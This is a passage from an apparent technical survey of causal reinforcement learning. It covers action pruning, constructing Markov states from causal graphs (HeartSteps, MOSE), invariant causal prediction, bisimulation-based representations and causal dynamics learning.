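Pruning is only reliable if the causal graph and the reward it starts from are right. Reduce drops a treatment when the treatment does not affect the chosen outcome. If the hospital later decides to count side effects as well, the dropped treatment may matter again, and someone has to repeat the reduction with the new outcome.

The graph must include hidden common causes as well as the ordinary arrows. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers were concerned about the need for a known graph, and one doubted that it would often be available. Wrongly adding an arrow only gives the agent more to try, but leaving out a real one can exclude the best action.

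Suppose the designer of the hospital system forgets that the patient's condition affects both the nurse's choice and the recovery. The graph becomes $Z \to X \to Y$. In a graph without hidden common causes, only the reward's parents are worth setting, so the system keeps do($X=0$) and do($X=1$) and discards the other seven arms. Both remaining arms cure half the patients, while the discarded arm do($Z=1$) would have cured all of them.

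The mistake can be detected in records from before the pruning. The wrong graph implies that the instruction and recovery are independent given the drug, but in those records, patients recover exactly when the instruction is 1. After the pruning, the system chooses every drug itself and the instruction becomes independent of recovery, so the new data fit the wrong graph however many patients the system treats.

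One safeguard is to keep trying the discarded actions occasionally. If the system treats 10,000 patients and reserves 1% of them for this, each of the seven discarded actions gets about 14 patients. All 14 recover under do($Z=1$), which would happen only about once in 16,000 times if the true recovery rate were one half. With 59,049 actions, 100 patients could test almost none of the discarded ones, so the designer would have to check the graph itself before pruning.

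## How is a Markov state built from a known graph?

Removing useless inputs from a treatment plan leaves each rule with the observations it needs for its own decision. Most RL algorithms also need the state to hold enough of the past to predict what comes next, because they estimate a state's value partly from the value of the next state.

Raw observations often fall short. A single frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. If the ball moves at constant speed, its next position is

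$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1},$$

which depends on the previous frame as well as the current one. Effects that take time to appear cause the same problem. So do rewards that depend on several decisions, like the evening reward in HeartSteps.

### Memory without a graph

The simplest remedy is frame stacking, which uses the last few observations as the state. Agents that play Atari games usually get the last four frames. The designer has to make this window of observations long enough to capture slow effects, but it then also contains everything else that happened in the meantime. With ten variables per step, a window of the current step and the ten before it holds 110 numbers, even if only one of the older values matters.

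A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers as its memory instead of a fixed window. At every step, it updates these numbers using their old values and the new observation. The network has to learn what to store, which can be hard, as recurrent SAC's failures with the Ant robot showed.

A designer who knows the causal graph can work out which old values matter before any learning starts.

### The state for HeartSteps

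Gao and colleagues do this for HeartSteps. Their graph simplifies one that experts drew and has six kinds of variable. In the notation, $d$ is the day and $k$ is the decision, from 1 to 5.

| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{d,k}$ | Steps in the 30 minutes before the decision | None in the graph |
| $A_{d,k}$ | Whether the app sends a suggestion | Whatever the policy uses |
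| $M_{d,k}$ | Steps in the 30 minutes after the decision | $A_{d,k}$, $C_{d,k}$, $E_{d-1}$, $R_{d-1}$ |
| $N_{d,k}$ | Immediate reaction that affects engagement, such as annoyance | $A_{d,k}$, $E_{d-1}$ |
| $E_d$ | Engagement, measured by how often the user has viewed the app's pages in the past week | $E_{d-1}$ and all five $N_{d,k}$ |
| $R_d$ | Commitment to being active, which is the reward | $R_{d-1}$, $E_d$ and all five $M_{d,k}$ |

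Suggestions are supposed to help by getting people to walk, and they can do harm by making people use the app less.

Gao and colleagues look for a state that is a dynamical Bayesian sufficient statistic. This means that the app can compute the state from what it has observed, and that once the state and the current action are known, the rest of the history carries no information about any future reward:

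$$(R_d, R_{d+1}, \dots) \perp \text{history} \mid S_{d,k}, A_{d,k}.$$

D-separation shows which variables such a state needs. Any path from a variable before decision $k$ to a later reward must step from a past variable to a future one. Causes come before effects, so this step follows an arrow out of the past variable. That variable is therefore the middle of a chain or a fork (or the start of the path), and conditioning on it blocks the path. A state that contains every past variable with an arrow into the future blocks all such paths.

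At the third decision, these variables are yesterday's engagement and commitment, the mediators $M$ and $N$ from the first two decisions, and the current context. The first two suggestions are not among them. Their only arrows go to their own mediators, which have already happened. In general, the state is

$$S_{d,k} = \big(E_{d-1},\; R_{d-1},\; M_{d,1},\dots,M_{d,k-1},\; N_{d,1},\dots,N_{d,k-1},\; C_{d,k}\big).$$

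So mediators can replace past actions, provided that every path from those actions to the future goes through a measured mediator. (The argument also assumes that the policy chooses later actions using only the state.)

HeartSteps V2 did not measure $N$, which leaves the path from a suggestion through $N$ to engagement open. The state for the available data therefore has to keep the past suggestions in place of $N$:

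$$S'_{d,k} = \big(E_{d-1},\; R_{d-1},\; M_{d,1},\dots,M_{d,k-1},\; A_{d,1},\dots,A_{d,k-1},\; C_{d,k}\big).$$

### What a better state is worth

If an app could measure $N$, it could do at least as well with $S$ as with $S'$. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that no state that fits their framework and can be computed from an app's observations allows a better policy than the sufficient statistic. Another state is strictly worse exactly when it merges situations and no single action is best in all of them.

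Suppose the morning suggestion annoys the user half the time. A second suggestion gains 0.6 if the first did not annoy them and loses 1 if it did. An app that measures annoyance sends the second suggestion only when the user is not annoyed, and gains 0.3 on average. An app that records only its own suggestions would lose 0.2 on average by sending the second one, so it doesn't send it and gains 0. If the second suggestion still gained 0.1 when the user was annoyed, both apps would always send it, and measuring annoyance would make no difference.

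Every sufficient statistic, including the day's full history, allows the same best value. Gao and colleagues recommend the smallest one, because known regret guarantees get worse as the state grows. It may be smaller than any list of variables from the graph. For example, if commitment depends only on the total number of steps after suggestions, the app can store one running total instead of up to four separate counts.

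### Five decisions that repeat every day

The state is different at each decision. In the morning there are no earlier walks to remember, and by the fifth decision there are four. The reward also arrives only after the fifth decision. Gao and colleagues therefore use a periodic MDP, which has a separate set of states, transition probabilities and rewards for each of the five decisions and repeats the whole cycle every day. They set the first four rewards to zero and discount only overnight, by a factor $\bar\gamma$. The Bellman equations become

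$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_{k+1}(S_{d,k+1}, a') \,\Big|\, s, a\Big] \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,4,$$

$$Q_5(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R_d + \bar\gamma \max_{a'} Q_1(S_{d+1,1}, a') \,\Big|\, s, a\Big].$$

The value of a morning suggestion thus includes its effect on the evening's reward and, through engagement, on later days.

The learning algorithm fits linear Q-functions. At the end of each day, it draws one plausible set of coefficients given the data so far, and the next day it takes the actions that are best under those coefficients. Separate models for the five decisions would have 60 coefficients. Gao and colleagues reduce this to 35 by letting the decisions share most coefficients that don't involve the current action.

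They tested the algorithm on 42 simulated users, each based on a participant in HeartSteps V2, for 252 days. There were 100 repetitions and four competitors:

- an agent that chooses all five of the day's actions in the morning, from 32 combinations
- an agent that treats each day as a separate episode and ignores effects on the next day
- an agent that decides by coin toss
- an agent that maximises the steps right after each suggestion, using Thompson sampling (acting on a randomly drawn plausible model).

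The new algorithm earned the highest average reward in six of seven simulated environments, although its confidence interval overlapped with Thompson sampling's in the basic one. Its advantage was clearest where suggestions did more harm to engagement. In the seventh environment, suggestions were so beneficial that the best policy was to send one nearly every time, and the agents that ignored delayed harm also found this policy.

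These environments rely heavily on the graph. On average, participants provided 69 days of data before the study ended or they dropped out, so most of each simulated trial is an extrapolation. HeartSteps V2 also had too few survey answers about commitment, so Gao and colleagues reconstructed the reward with a model based on the graph, using the number of times people were active the next day without a prompt.

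### More information did not always mean more reward

Gao and colleagues also ran their algorithm with three different states in an extra environment, where earlier walks change how well later suggestions work.

| State | Variables at the fifth decision | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's $E$ and $R$, past suggestions, current context, steps after each suggestion | 11 | Highest |
| Yesterday's $E$ and $R$, past suggestions, current context, steps before each suggestion | 11 | Lower |
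| Yesterday's $E$ and $R$, past suggestions | 6 | About the same as the row above |

The state in the top row, $S'$, did better than the state with earlier contexts because the steps after a suggestion include the part of the user's response that nobody could have predicted from the steps before it.

Of the other two states, the one with 11 variables contains everything in the one with six, and its best policy is better. The algorithm still earned no more with the larger state, because it had to estimate more coefficients from the same few hundred days. The optimality theorem is about the best policy that a state allows, which an agent with little data may never find.

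Three of the seven environments were designed to violate the graph's assumptions. One added an arrow from yesterday's commitment to today's engagement. Another added direct arrows from suggestions to commitment, as if there were an unmeasured mediator. The third let yesterday's engagement and commitment affect the contexts. The algorithm still beat its competitors, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it is robust to a misspecified graph.

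This conclusion is too broad, because none of the three errors changes which variables belong in the state. $S'$ already includes yesterday's engagement, yesterday's commitment and the past suggestions. With $S$, which leaves out past suggestions, the direct arrows from suggestions to commitment would have mattered. An arrow from the morning context to the evening's commitment would make $S'$ insufficient too, since the app does not keep each context after the decision. The tests do not include such an error.

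### An algorithm for any known graph

Gao and colleagues derived the HeartSteps state from one particular kind of graph. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, May 2026, revised October 2026) gives a procedure for building a Markov state from any known time-series graph, which has a node for every variable at every time step and arrows that run forward in time or within a step.

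Xu and colleagues call a state valid if it meets two conditions:

1. Given the current state and action, the next state is independent of all earlier states.
2. The best policy based on the state earns as much as the best policy based on the full history.

Both are necessary. An empty state satisfies the first condition perfectly, but an agent that uses it cannot respond to anything.

The October version translates this definition into four conditions on the graph. The state must contain the direct causes of the current reward. It must also contain everything observed so far that directly affects the new variables in the next state. Once the state is known, no variable that the agent has dropped may still be connected to those new variables. Finally, a variable that appears in two states must appear in every state between them. If Wednesday's state includes Monday's workout but Tuesday's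 does not, Monday's state helps predict Wednesday's even when Tuesday's is known, which violates the Markov property.

To construct a valid state, the algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards. At each step $t$ it collects

- anything in the next state that has already happened by step $t$
- the direct causes, up to step $t$, of anything in the next state that has not happened yet
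- the direct causes of the current reward.

Here is an invented example with three variables. Every morning a fitness app records how hard the user trained over the past day ($X_t$), how sore they are ($Y_t$) and how much they complain ($Z_t$). It then decides whether to suggest a workout ($A_t$). The arrows are

- $A_t \to X_{t+1}$: a suggestion affects the next day's training record
- $X_{t-1} \to Y_{t+1}$: soreness appears two days after training is recorded
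- $Y_t \to Z_t$: sore users complain
- $Y_t \to R_t$ and $A_t \to R_t$: the reward depends on soreness and the suggestion.

The second arrow skips a day, so today's three observations do not form a Markov state. The algorithm builds the states as follows, starting from the last day $T$:

| Day | Already in the next state | Causes of the next state's new variables | Causes of the reward | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
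| $T$ | – | – | $Y_T$ | $Y_T$ |
| $T-1$ | – | $X_{T-2}$ | $Y_{T-1}$ | $X_{T-2},\, Y_{T-1}$ |
| $T-2$ | $X_{T-2}$ | $X_{T-3}$ | $Y_{T-2}$ | $X_{T-2},\, X_{T-3},\, Y_{T-2}$ |
| $T-3$ | $X_{T-3}$ | $X_{T-4}$ | $Y_{T-3}$ | $X_{T-3},\, X_{T-4},\, Y_{T-3}$ |

The table leaves out the current action, which the agent always knows. On day $T-2$ and every earlier day, the state consists of today's training record, yesterday's training record and today's soreness. It never includes complaints because they don't affect any other variable. If all variables are yes-or-no, this state has 8 possible values, while a window of two full days has 64.

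Arrows between variables on the same day require an extra step. Suppose $Z_t$ instead measures sleep, which affects the same morning's soreness and depends on the previous night's sleep. Tomorrow's soreness then depends on tomorrow's sleep, which the app has not yet measured. The algorithm traces tomorrow's sleep back to today's and adds today's sleep to the state.

Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting state is minimal, meaning that if any variable is removed, the smaller state is invalid in some environment with the same graph. The proof constructs an environment where the agent must match its action to the missing variable. If that variable is 1 with probability $p$, the agent succeeds at most $\max(p, 1-p)$ of the time. This is a worst case, and an agent that ignored training would lose very little in an environment where training hardly affects soreness.

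There can also be more than one minimal state. If one variable is always the exact opposite of another, the state can include either one, which makes the other redundant.

The May version measured the saving on 100 random graphs with ten variables per step:

| Longest delay in steps | Variables in the minimal state (average) | Variables in the full window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 17 | 30 |
| 5 | about 28 | 60 |
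| 10 | about 36 | 110 |

The averages cover whole episodes, including the first steps, when there is less history to store. The full window here is the current step plus a number of earlier steps equal to the longest delay.

Gao and colleagues use a causal graph to construct a Markov state from raw variables that are not Markov within a day. They assume that a fixed set of each day's variables separates the next day from the past. Xu and colleagues, who published a year later and cite this paper, write that existing causal RL work "typically assumes Markovian states are provided" and uses causality only to speed up learning. This is a fair description of most methods in the area, but not of Gao and colleagues' method. Xu and colleagues add a general algorithm, conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient, and a proof that no variable in the resulting state can be dropped.

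### Why a minimal state may not help a neural network

In the simulations in the May version, Xu and colleagues found that the minimal state did about as well as the full window with delays of up to 2, 5 or 10 steps, although a smaller state should be easier to learn from. They used random environments with ten variables per step and episodes of 25 steps. For each setting, they trained Q-networks for a million episodes in 17 environments, twice in each.

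The proposed remedy is Multi-Order State Exposure (MOSE). In the May version, the network trains on each batch of data several times, first receiving only the current observations, then the current and previous ones, and so on up to the full window. A value that never occurs in the data fills the missing inputs. Hiding parts of the history is meant to help the network learn which parts matter. Causal MOSE adds one more training step, in which the network receives only the minimal state.

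MOSE beat the minimal state, the full window and a state with only the direct causes of the reward. This held throughout training, at every delay, and in both linear and nonlinear environments. Causal MOSE did even better in the linear environments. In the nonlinear ones, its lead over MOSE shrank as the delays grew and almost disappeared at ten steps.

The May version also tested MOSE on the Atari game Gopher, whose causal graph is unknown. The baseline was Rainbow, a strong deep RL algorithm, with the usual four frames as input. Over a million steps of play, Rainbow with MOSE consistently scored higher than Rainbow alone.

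The October version of MOSE selects individual variables. An attention layer learns to score the relevance of every value in the history. The Q-network receives the values that score above a learned threshold and a record of which values they are. Causal MOSE forces the layer to keep the whole minimal state. The October version adds tests on the Atari games BattleZone and Krull, and its abstract reports that MOSE consistently beat agents with a single window. The advantage was small in a harder simulation with 20 variables per step and more complicated nonlinear effects, where all methods earned similar rewards.

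Xu and colleagues conclude that networks need "controlled redundancy" because variables that are unnecessary in theory can still help a network estimate values from limited data. This is plausible, since a redundant variable may be close to a quantity that the network would otherwise have to compute from several other variables.

But redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, because the full window has the most redundancy and did no better than the minimal state. The May version of MOSE differs in that its inputs keep changing during training, which may stop the network from relying too much on patterns in its early data. Two of Xu and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When they gave Rainbow as many training steps per batch as MOSE, Rainbow's score on Gopher fell, which they attribute to overfitting on early games. In the October version, they compared errors on training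 and test data. The gap was usually smaller with MOSE or Causal MOSE than with the minimal state in the middle and later steps of an episode, but this pattern was less consistent at the earliest steps.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by hiding random parts of the minimal state during training, without adding redundant variables. If this worked as well as MOSE, the benefit would come from the changing inputs.

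The amount of data may also explain why the minimal state did not help. A million episodes of 25 steps give 25 million decisions, whereas a HeartSteps user faces 1,260. Extra inputs do more harm when data is scarce, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of states, where a state with six variables performed about as well as a more informative one. With 25 million decisions, a network has plenty of data to learn which inputs to ignore. If the graph sped up learning only in the first thousand episodes, the difference would be hard to see on a learning curve that covers a million.

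MOSE did not select exactly the minimal state. As training went on in the October tests, it discarded more irrelevant variables, but also more variables that belong to the minimal state. Some of the discarded minimal-state variables may have been replaceable by others. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rest are errors caused by limited data, and conjecture that with enough data MOSE would find the minimal state or an equivalent one.

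### What both constructions assume

Both methods take the graph as given and need causal sufficiency. Gao and colleagues assume it directly. Xu and colleagues assume that the noise terms of all variables are independent, which rules out hidden common causes and implies the causal Markov condition. They point out that a graph such as $X_0 \to X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ does not show whether the same hidden noise affects all four variables.

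For example, suppose a user's activity each day is the sum of a fixed personal level and independent daily noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After one day, the best prediction for tomorrow is half of that day's activity. After nine days, it is 0.9 times the average of all nine. Every past day helps predict the next, so a state that contains only today's activity is not Markov. Gao and colleagues' algorithm learns separately for each user, so a trait that never changes causes no problem there, but a hidden illness that lasts two weeks would.

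Neither construction needs positivity, because someone who knows the graph can choose the state before collecting any data. Learning the value of each action does require positivity. Gao and colleagues' algorithm explores by choosing actions with a coin toss for the first week and relies on its random draws of coefficients afterwards. Researchers need the probability of each action to analyse a trial afterwards, but Gao and colleagues don't yet have a method for calculating it under this procedure. Xu and colleagues leave exploration largely to the RL algorithm that uses the state.

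The methods differ most in what has to stay the same over time. In Gao and colleagues' method, the five decisions within a day can follow completely different rules, but those rules must be the same every day. Xu and colleagues' simulated environments may change at every step, as long as the agent can replay the same episode many times, which a health app can't do. If a user of the app gradually stops responding to suggestions, the rules change from day to day, even though all the arrows in the graph are still correct. Adding the number of suggestions sent so far to the state would solve this if the user's response depended on that number and not, say, on the season.

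## Which state features stay valid when the environment changes?

A state built from a causal graph contains the features that matter in one environment. When a robot leaves the laboratory, the walls, lighting and camera positions change, and its designer needs to know which features will still predict rewards. One approach is to compare several training environments and keep the features whose relation to the reward is the same in all of them.

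### Finding causes by comparing environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). Let $Y$ be a target variable and $X_S$ its direct causes. Changing the causes, or any other variable, leaves the equation that produces $Y$ as it was. Therefore, for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ that do not intervene on $Y$ itself,

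$$P_e(Y \mid X_S) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X_S).$$

Suppose a robot picks up objects in two rooms. In both, an attempt succeeds 80% of the time if the gripper is aligned with the object and 20% of the time if not. The gripper is aligned on half of the attempts in room A and three quarters in room B. In room A, the easy objects stand in front of a green wall, so the background is green on 90% of aligned attempts and 10% of misaligned ones. In room B, the easy objects stand in front of a grey wall, so the background is green on 10% of aligned attempts and 90% of misaligned ones.

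| Attempts | Success in room A | Success in room B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 65% |
| Green background | 74% | 35% |
| Grey background | 26% | 78% |
| Gripper aligned | 80% | 80% |
| Gripper not aligned | 20% | 20% |

A robot that learned in room A to grasp only in front of green walls would do badly in room B.

ICP tests every set of features. The empty set fails because the overall success rate differs between the rooms, and the background alone also fails. Alignment alone passes, and so does alignment with background, because the background colour adds no information once the alignment is known. ICP keeps only the features that appear in every passing set, so here it keeps only alignment.

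In the linear version, a set passes if a single regression fits all environments with the same coefficients and noise variance. If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, ICP includes a false cause at most 5% of the time. This guarantee does not require faithfulness, but the method is conservative. With data from a single environment, the empty set always counts as invariant, so ICP identifies no causes. The search also requires a lot of computation, since 20 features already form about a million sets.

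### One hidden state behind many images

A robot with a camera receives pixels instead of a list of features. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends ICP to RL and models this situation with block MDPs. A block MDP has hidden states $s$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and an emission function $q(x \mid s)$ that generates the observation $x$. One state can produce many images, but each image can come from only one state. The environments differ only in $q$.

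The aim is to group images so that the agent can treat each group as a single state. A model-irrelevance abstraction, also called a bisimulation, puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(x_1,a) = R(x_2,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(G \mid x_1,a) = P(G \mid x_2,a).$$

For a dishwashing robot, two images that differ only in the kitchen wallpaper can share a group, but two images with different amounts of dirt on the plates cannot. Giving every image its own group also satisfies the definition, so a useful abstraction must merge as many images as the conditions allow.

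### Why the reward's ancestors are enough

When the observation is a list of variables, Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward's causal ancestors form such an abstraction. The ancestors are the direct causes of the reward, the causes of those causes, and so on. Two observations that agree on all of them have the same expected reward. They also lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, because the ancestors' next values depend only on the current values of their direct causes, which are ancestors too.

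The agent needs more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent also needs both velocities to predict their next values.

The linear algorithm applies ICP to the reward, then to each cause it finds, and stops when no new variables appear. In a test with three variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each depended on their own previous value, and $x_3$ depended on the previous value of $x_2$. Using data from three training environments, the algorithm selected $x_1$ and $x_2$. When the experimenters then set $x_3$ to new values, predictions from the selected variables had no generalization error. An ordinary regression had put some weight on $x_3$, and even a weight of 0.01 causes an error of 10 when $x_3$ is set to 1,000.

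### Learning the abstraction from images

For images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search over sets with a neural network method called MISA. One encoder, $\phi$, extracts the part of the image that should be common to all environments. A second encoder, $\psi$, extracts the rest. MISA predicts the next value of each part separately, and a decoder combines the two predictions into a predicted next image. Training minimises

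$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi)),$$

where $J_D$ is the error in the predicted image and $J_R$ the error in the reward predicted from $\phi$. The classifier $C$ tries to guess from $\phi(x)$ which environment an image came from. Its entropy $H$ measures how unsure it is, so the last term rewards the encoder for removing clues about the environment.

This penalty can remove too much. In the grasping example, a classifier that knows only whether the gripper is aligned can identify the room 62.5% of the time, because alignment is more common in room B. A strong penalty would therefore push out the one feature that matters. (The MMD penalty on reward models had the same weakness.)

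Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of a learned model in a new environment that differs only in irrelevant ways. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest expected error in training, $L$ a limit on how fast predictions change with the representation, and $W$ the distance between the distributions of $\phi(x)$ in the two environments. The average error in the new environment is then at most

$$\delta + 2LW.$$

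With $\delta = 0.05$, $L = 1$ and $W = 0.1$, this is 0.25. If $\phi$ contains no information about the background and the agent behaves as before, $W$ is zero and only the training error remains. A designer cannot compute $W$ without data from the new environment. Zhang and colleagues also say the theorem's requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

The experiments, each with ten runs, were small even for 2020. In one, MISA learned to predict a simulated cheetah's movements against two background colours. Against two new colours, its error was lower than that of a model trained on the pooled data. In an imitation task with two training camera angles, errors at a third angle grew more slowly with MISA than with the baselines. A third experiment used a pole-balancing task and added a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in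 the test. Only the original variable was noisy, which encouraged the agent to use the copy. MISA's reward dropped much less between training and test than that of SAC trained on both environments together.

### What the training environments can reveal

These methods need training environments that differ in the right ways. ICP can find the causes of a reward only if the distribution of those causes varies across environments. If the gripper had been aligned on half of the attempts in both rooms, the overall success rate would have been 50% in both, the empty set would have passed the invariance test, and ICP would have returned nothing. But the proof about the reward's ancestors assumes that environments intervene only on variables other than those ancestors, because otherwise the hidden states would follow different rules in different environments. The three-variable test broke this assumption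 because its training environments changed the noise in every variable.

The two requirements are compatible if the agent starts from different situations or behaves differently in each environment, because this changes how often each situation occurs without changing what follows from it. Varied behaviour can also help with policy confounding, discussed in *Breaking Habits* (2025), in which an agent's own policy creates spurious correlations. A robot that always takes the same corridor to the coffee machine may learn to rely on a poster it passes, and fail when it has to come from the other side.

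A feature that never changes during training cannot be exposed as spurious. Suppose a lamp is on in every training room, which we write as lamp = 1, and consider the formula

$$\text{success rate} = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \text{aligned} + w \times (\text{lamp} - 1).$$

The last term is zero in every training room, so all values of $w$ fit the data equally well, however much data there is. In a room where the lamp is off, the predictions differ by as much as the values of $w$ do. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that if you add a variable that is constant in training to a valid abstraction, the new abstraction is valid in all the training environments but may fail in a new one.

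ICP would leave the lamp out, because alignment passes the invariance test without it. This is right if the lamp is irrelevant but wrong if the robot cannot see in the dark. The data are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows how the robot works can tell which one applies.

The approach also requires the mechanism that produces the reward to stay the same. If room B had a stronger gripper that raised the success rate of aligned attempts to 95%, even the true cause would fail the invariance test. The block property must hold too. If two equally common states with values 0 and 1 produce the same image, any estimate based on that image alone has an average error of at least 0.5. Frame stacking can sometimes restore the property.

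### Distances instead of groups

Exact groups are fragile, because a difference of 0.001 in reward is enough to separate two states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, therefore used a bisimulation distance, which measures how much two states differ in their rewards and in what follows. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), encodes two images as vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ and minimises

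$$\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j)\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the observed reward, $\hat P$ the predicted distribution of the next vector and $W_2$ a distance between distributions. If two images show the same robot pose in front of different videos, and the rewards and predictions agree, the loss pulls their vectors together. Unlike MISA, DBC does not need to know which environment an image came from, and it does not have to reconstruct images.

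A reconstruction-based method generally did best with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the other methods tested when natural videos were shown behind the robot. In a driving simulator, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that trains an encoder to predict the reward and its own next output. However, DBC's crashes were harder than DeepMDP's.

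An encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running. The supporting theorem applies to a new reward if all its causal ancestors are also ancestors of the old reward. It does not cover picking up objects, because training an encoder for walking does not require it to represent them.

### Keeping the factors that change

Discarding everything that varies between environments can remove information a policy needs. If a hard push is right under strong gravity and a gentle push is right under weak gravity, a policy that ignores gravity cannot choose correctly in both environments. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) add in *AdaRL* that the part common to all environments may shrink as the number of environments grows.

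AdaRL gives each environment a short list of change factors, such as gravity or image noise, and learns masks that show which variables each factor affects. The policy receives only the state variables and change factors that can affect present or future rewards. A colour change, for example, affects how the agent reads the image but not what it should do. In a new environment, AdaRL estimates the factors from a few observations and applies the existing policy without further training. The proof that the policy's inputs are minimal and sufficient assumes the causal Markov condition and faithfulness.

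The table shows average scores over 30 runs of CartPole with image observations, using 50 samples from the new environment. PSM is an earlier method that gives similar representations to states that call for similar behaviour.

| What changed | Fixed policy from pooled data | PSM | AdaRL | Trained in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, within the training range | 1,032 | 1,440 | 1,697 | 1,931 |
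| Gravity, outside it | 70 | 274 | 353 | 409 |
| Cart mass, within the training range | 609 | 1,892 | 1,913 | 2,005 |
| Cart mass, outside it | 216 | 1,033 | 1,468 | 1,499 |

AdaRL's lead over PSM was statistically significant in every row except the third. AdaRL used the 50 samples only to adapt, after first using 10,000 trials of 40 steps from each training environment.

### How invariance compares with augmentation and more environments

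*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) later compared DBC and four other distance-based methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 task configurations. DBC was consistently the worst, while SAC and DeepMDP did well. The greyscale videos common in earlier studies were hardly more difficult for those two than a plain background. Implementation details had a large effect. On one task, normalising the encoder's output raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926. Encoders trained on the distance loss alone filtered out less noise than encoders trained to predict their own next output.

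That result favours enforcing the bisimulation conditions directly. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VIBES. Its encoder compresses the history into a short vector, from which a model predicts the reward and the next vector. An adversary also predicts the next vector, but from the full history. If the adversary does better, the encoder has lost useful information, and training corrects this. An encoder that kept everything would also pass this test, so VIBES excludes distractions by relying on the vector's limited capacity.

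Freed and colleagues used six tasks with changing robot colours, moving cameras and background videos that the agents had not seen in training:

| Method | Approach | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Bisimulation | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | Bisimulation | 606 |
| HRSSM | Bisimulation | 599 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | Reconstruction | 417 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | Augmentation | 343 |
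| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction | 277 |
| SAC + RAD | Augmentation | 270 |
| DBC | Bisimulation distance | 68 |

This is the strongest evidence for bisimulation so far, but the augmentation results come from a 2021 benchmark and leave out newer methods such as SVEA. Neither this comparison nor the one by Luo and colleagues includes MISA, so they do not show whether comparing labelled environments, the distinctive idea of ICP, helps. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their CausalPPO closes at least 99.8% of the performance gap due to spurious features, but it is built to ignore those features, so someone must have already identified them.

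An agent does not always need to ignore the background. On two robot-arm tasks with photographs of real rooms as backgrounds, VIBES and DreamerV3 did not differ significantly in performance. In the cube-lifting task, 41% of the nearest neighbours of an image in DreamerV3's representation showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES. DreamerV3 had evidently stored the background and still learned the task, although it needed three times as many parameters.

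Training on more environments helps, but slowly. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), the success rate from new viewpoints rose from 27% to 43% when the number of training environments increased from 100 to 10,000. With 10,000 environments, increasing the number of artificial variations of each state from 5 to 20 raised the success rate from 38% to 48%.

Such variations are a form of data augmentation, in which the designer crops, recolours or overlays training images and trains the agent to treat the versions alike. *DeGuV* (2025) warns that this makes training more complex and less sample-efficient. But a single real environment can be enough. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains an agent in one fixed environment with overlays and random recolouring. *VIGOR* (2026) uses only clean training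 images, and notes that invariance methods for model-based RL typically need distractions during training or extra data at test time.

Augmentation is in effect an intervention on the image, and the designer has to know that the reward does not depend on what the augmentation changes. Recolouring is harmless for the grasping robot, but it could teach a self-driving car to ignore the difference between red and green lights. Augmentation can also supply variation that the training environments lack. If the lamp is on in every room, the designer can darken some of the images, provided that the robot can grasp in the dark.

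## Can an agent learn the graph of its environment and discard irrelevant variables?

Data augmentation works only if the designer knows what the agent can safely ignore. An agent can also try to find this out itself by learning which variables in its environment affect which others. It can do this in a single environment and then keep only the variables that matter for its task.

### Where the savings come from

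Most of these methods assume a factored MDP. Its state is a list of variables $s_1, \dots, s_d$, and the next value of each variable depends only on its own direct causes:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(s'_i \mid \text{direct causes of } s'_i).$$

In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no variables, this cut the numbers to learn from about 2.1 million to 80. If the ten variables change independently of one another given the current state and action, the agent can predict each one separately. It then needs one probability per variable for each of the 2,048 state-action pairs, or 20,480 numbers. Limiting each variable to three causes then shrinks its table from 2,048 entries to 8.

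An agent that does not know the causal graph can test the possible arrows one at a time. Each of the ten state variables has 11 possible causes (the ten state variables and the action), so there are 110 arrows to test. These arrows can form about $10^{33}$ graphs, too many for any agent to search.

### One test for each arrow

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, introduced a method called CDL that does this. To decide whether variable $i$ affects the next value of variable $j$, CDL compares two predictions of $s'_j$. One uses the action and the whole state, and the other leaves out $s_i$. The average advantage of the full prediction is the conditional mutual information:

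$$\mathrm{CMI}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s'_j \mid s, a)}{P(s'_j \mid s \text{ without } s_i,\; a)}\right].$$

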